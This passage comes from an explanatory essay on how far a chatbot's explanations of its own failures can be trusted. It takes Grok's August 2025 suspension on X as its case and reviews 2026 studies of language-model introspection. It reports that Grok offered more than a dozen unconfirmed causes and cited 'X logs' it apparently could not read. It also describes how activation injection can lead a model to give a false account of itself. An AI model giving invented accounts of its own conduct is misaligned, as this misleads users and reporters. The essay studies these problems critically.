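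Her proposal makes sense because a conscious system, if one existed, could still draw on its own experience when cut off from human writing. A chatbot has no comparable source for why the platform suspended it, so cutting it off from posts about the suspension can stop it from copying them but won't give it the information it needs to answer.

### What each safeguard would have changed in August 2025

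Only access to records would have given Grok evidence about why X suspended it. Other measures that could make a chatbot's account more trustworthy would mainly have helped readers see that Grok had no such evidence.

Grok's explanation of its suspension could count as independent evidence if it drew on the log entry that X's systems recorded at the time, since that entry predates every theory about the cause. X could have let Grok read the entry for its own account without opening other users' records. A useful entry would give the time, the rule, the post if there was one, and whether a person or an automatic filter made the decision.

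The effect on a reader's confidence could be large. The hypothetical reader from earlier was 33% confident in the Gaza explanation after seeing other people's speculation. Suppose Grok definitely had access to the record and reported it correctly 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, it ignored the record, and in 40% of those it repeated the speculation about Gaza. Grok would then name Gaza with probability 0.97 if Gaza was the cause and 0.02 if it was not. The likelihood ratio would be 48.5, and the reader's confidence should rise to about 96%.

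This calculation assumes that readers know about the access. One of Grok's August replies cited "X logs", but readers could not tell from the reply alone whether Grok could really read them. X would have had to document any such access and mark the replies that used it. The calculation also assumes that the entry is accurate and specific. An entry that recorded only "hateful conduct, automated" would have ruled out some of Grok's explanations but would not have identified a post.

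Even then, Grok's account would have been independent of the public's guesses but not of X. If X had also issued a statement based on the same log entry, Grok's agreement with it would have added almost no evidence.

A visible search trace would show what a chatbot had read before answering, much like asking witnesses what they have read. If each August reply had linked to its trace, readers could have seen whether Grok had read posts blaming Gaza before it gave the same explanation. The traces would probably have included links to any such posts, and the posts' timestamps might have shown who first proposed the explanation. For the reply about "inappropriate posts", a trace could have shown whether xAI's statement of 8 July was among the search results.

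A trace like this would usually have reduced confidence in a reply, either by showing that the reply relied on strangers' guesses or by showing that Grok had found nothing about the cause. The software would have to produce the trace automatically, because a model that wrote its own list of sources could invent the list as easily as the explanation.

If the chatbot had written "Users on X think I was suspended over Gaza," it would have fairly summarized what people were posting, and reporters could hardly have presented the reply as an admission. Naming the source might also have helped readers discount repetition, as people did with the bear sighting in the experiments by Yousif and colleagues. But a named source is useful only if readers can open it, and nobody could check the one the chatbot gave, "per X logs."

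A plain "I don't know" would have been the most accurate answer available to Grok on 11 August, and it would have left reporters with little to put in a headline except the suspension itself. It would also have made any later answer more informative, because when a chatbot that nearly always declines to guess names a cause, that is some evidence that it has information about the cause.

Developers can influence how readily a model gives a positive answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) shows this for a different kind of question. Researchers altered the internal workings of language models on some trials and asked on every trial whether the model noticed anything. An early version of one model, Gemma 3, reported an alteration in 42.3% of the trials that had none. The finished version never did. But the training that stopped these false alarms also seems to have suppressed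 correct reports. When the researchers removed the model's learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of the alterations, up from 10.8%, and false alarms rose to 7.3%. If a developer trained a chatbot to deny knowledge of incidents by default, its denials would likewise become less informative.

xAI could have kept its own statements apart from Grok's generated text by publishing them from an account other than @grok or labelling them clearly. Readers would then have known whether staff wrote the post announcing Grok's return, and that no one at the company had approved the explanations that followed. The following January, reporters would have had less excuse for treating Grok's remarks about "lapses in safeguards" as a corporate response.

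Separation lets readers see who made a statement but gives them no reason to believe it. A company can give them one by attaching something outsiders can check. xAI did this on 15 July 2025, when its statement about Grok 4's searches referred readers to the changed instructions on GitHub. As Willison's links show, anyone could compare the old and new lines. The comparison confirmed what xAI had changed in its published files, but not that the files matched the prompt in use or that xAI had diagnosed the problem correctly. X published nothing comparable about the suspension.

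### Whether models can report on their own workings

The best case for listening to chatbots comes from experiments in which models have accurately reported something about themselves that was not in the text they were given. Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tested this on several versions of its model Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent, among other things, what the text is about. Lindsey recorded the activations for a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented that concept.

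Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed one. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept correctly and reported an injected thought before mentioning the word. Otherwise, a model that had already written "dust" could infer the answer from its own text. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

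The concept was not in the prompt, so the model could not have copied it from there. But the result depended heavily on the explanation given before the question. When Lindsey only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injection. People who ask a chatbot about an incident usually ask this simpler kind of question. Lindsey also warns that other details in the successful answers, such as descriptions of how the injected thought felt, may be confabulated.

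Another of his experiments is closer to asking a chatbot about something it has posted. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he also added the pattern for "bread" to the activations from just before that answer, the model tended to say it had meant to write the word. Its judgment was evidently based on some trace of its earlier processing. The experiment also shows that someone who can alter the activations can make the model give a false account.

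Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download. Qwen's detection rate reached 53.9% at the best injection point, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. "Apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then make up the content.

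This conclusion is plausible, though a general tendency to say yes may explain part of the detection result. With one of the settings that produced good results, Qwen also answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so that tendency doesn't explain the whole effect.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models are detecting injections in particular. They added trials that used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without changing its activations. Four models often reported these as injections too, even after the researchers explained the difference. A model that responds to anything odd would pass the original test without being able to tell what had been done to it.

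Models can also seem to report on themselves when they are only reading their own output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could guess the setting just as well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that models have special access to their own workings for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but that this access is neither universal nor reliable.

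Models' ability to introspect may improve. The most capable models Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, also did best, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a small amount of extra training raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts the model had not trained on. A future model might therefore give a good account of why it wrote a particular post, at least if it could still draw on the processing that produced the post.

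Such a model still could not have explained the August suspension. In these experiments, the model had to report a pattern in its own activations that was present while it was answering or shortly before. X's decision was never in Grok's activations. When users asked about the suspension, Grok was also answering in a separate run, without the activations from the run that had produced any offending post. Perfect introspection might have let Grok report that it was guessing, which would have been valuable, but it would not have improved the guess.

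### Whether to ask a chatbot at all

The technology journalist Benj Edwards and the sociologist Alex Hanna, among others, hold that only the developer's records can settle questions about a chatbot's failures. Grok's August replies support this view, since it gave more than a dozen explanations and nobody has been able to confirm any of them. But the developer's records might not have been enough in this case. xAI's records could show what Grok had searched for and posted, but the reason for the suspension was in X's records.

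Companies also have their own interests. Musk's "dumb error" was the least embarrassing explanation available, and he gave no details that anyone could check. In July, xAI had blamed an instruction that did not appear in its published prompts. A company that controls the records can choose what to release and when, or release nothing, as X did.

This doesn't mean people should trust the chatbot more. The developer trains it and writes its instructions, so it isn't an outside check on the developer. Its explanations can also be convenient for the company. Schneider warns that if people accept that a chatbot is conscious, its maker could respond to some harm by claiming that the system "made up its own mind". Grok's apology in January 2026 helped xAI in a milder way, because it took the place of an apology from the company.

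Chatbots sometimes reveal things their developers had not announced. In February 2025, Grok told users about an instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump, and an xAI engineer confirmed it. If people had refused on principle to ask Grok about itself, the instruction might have stayed hidden longer. Grok's answer was useful as a lead because it was a specific claim about an existing text that someone at xAI could look up.

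Some of the August replies also contained claims that people could try to check. Al-Sibai's unsuccessful search for the Gaza post was a sensible way to test one of them, whereas "platform glitch" gave a reporter nothing to look for. Producing a checkable claim takes a chatbot almost no effort, but following it up can take a reporter hours, so it makes sense to start with claims that name a post, a time or an instruction.

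Reporters can also use the chatbot's answers to ask the company better questions. On 11 August they could have asked X which post, if any, triggered the suspension, which rule it applied, and whether a filter or a person made the decision. X might still have given a self-serving answer, but outsiders could have compared it with the posts on Grok's timeline, the screenshots of the notice and the time of the suspension.
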